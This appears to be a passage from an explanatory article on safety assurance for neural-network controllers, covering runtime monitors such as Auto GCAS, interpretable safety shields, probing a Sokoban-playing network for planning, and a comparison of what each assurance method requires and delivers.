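Runtime assurance is already used in flight, with a human pilot in place of the neural network. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried Auto GCAS, a system that predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot does not react in time, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. Such a recovery disrupts a flight much less than deploying a parachute, so an unnecessary one matters less.

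### A safety filter that people can read

A safety filter, or shield, blocks unsafe actions and lets the network choose among the rest, which is less drastic than switching to another controller. Designers usually compute a shield from a model of the plant and store it as a large table of states and allowed actions. The table may guarantee safety, but a reader cannot tell from it why an action is forbidden.

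*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains the shield instead of the network. Its program computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of a safety violation if the controller takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards. It then sorts the states into four categories. In a safe state, every action's risk is below a chosen limit, and in a critical state only some actions meet that limit. In a dangerous state, no action does, so the shield allows only the least risky one. In an unsafe state, a safety violation has already happened.

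The explanation has three levels. In their example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7, and someone asks why the car may not keep its speed:

- The first decision tree classifies the state as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 m away.
- The second shows that braking is the only allowed action because the distance is below 5 m.
- The third shows what would happen otherwise. The car would move to position 5, and from there even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

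Splitting the explanation into levels keeps the trees fairly small. The table gives the number of entries in the shield and the number of nodes in each tree, with averages for the second level:

| Task | Shield | One tree for everything | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three-lane road, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
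| Taxiing aircraft, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Unlike the docking trees, the first-level tree puts every state of the model in the right category, so it has no fidelity error. It also describes the part of the system that provides the guarantee. The trees do not explain why the network chooses one allowed action over another, but the safety argument doesn't depend on that.

The guarantee requires a model that has a finite number of states and describes the real plant well enough. The risk limit applies to each action separately. If a controller takes ten actions that each carry an independent 5% risk, a limit of 7.5% allows all of them, but the chance of at least one violation is about 40%. Rieder and colleagues avoid this problem in the road and taxiing tasks by setting the limit to zero. The trees are small partly because the researchers supplied useful quantities such as the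 distance to the nearest vehicle. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

### Reading the network itself

Some researchers look for meaning in the values that a network computes between its inputs and its outputs. One of the clearest results for a controller comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025), which studied a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody had programmed the network to plan ahead or given it the rules of the game.

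Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would track where the player and boxes will move. They fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the network's internal values, to predict the direction from which the player will next enter each square and the direction in which a box will next leave it. The probes worked well, and the predicted routes improved as the network did more internal computation before moving. The researchers then altered the internal values to represent a different route, and the network often followed it. This last step matters most because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

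This is stronger evidence about mechanism than any number of queries could give, but it shows only that the network forms plans and acts on them, not that the plans are safe. The probes are right most of the time on the puzzles tested, whereas a proof covers every state in its range. They also can detect only the concepts the researchers thought to look for. The Sokoban network has a memory and revises its plan over several rounds of computation, but the docking network has no memory and only two hidden layers, so it may contain nothing that resembles a plan.

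### What each method assumes

| Method | What it needs | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | Queries to the network | Hypotheses about its behaviour, which someone still has to test |
| Network verification | The weights, a written property and a bounded range of inputs | A proof or a counterexample, for the commands only |
| Closed-loop reachability | The weights, a plant model, a set of unsafe states and a bounded set of starting states | A proof that the modelled plant stays safe, or no answer |
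| Runtime assurance | A plant model, a set of unsafe states, reliable sensors and safe actions to fall back on | Protection from the network's mistakes as far as the model holds, with some unnecessary interventions |
| Reading the internals | The weights and a guess about what the network represents | Evidence about how one particular network works |

The methods can also be combined. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state that their analysis did not prove safe. Based on their results, it would switch in about a quarter of the starting states where the intruder approaches from the front left or front right. Proving more states safe would reduce the number of switches.

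The buyer of a sealed autopilot has fewer options, because she has no access to the network's weights to verify or read them. She can still install a monitor if she can measure the vessel's speed and distance independently and intercept the autopilot's commands to the thrusters.
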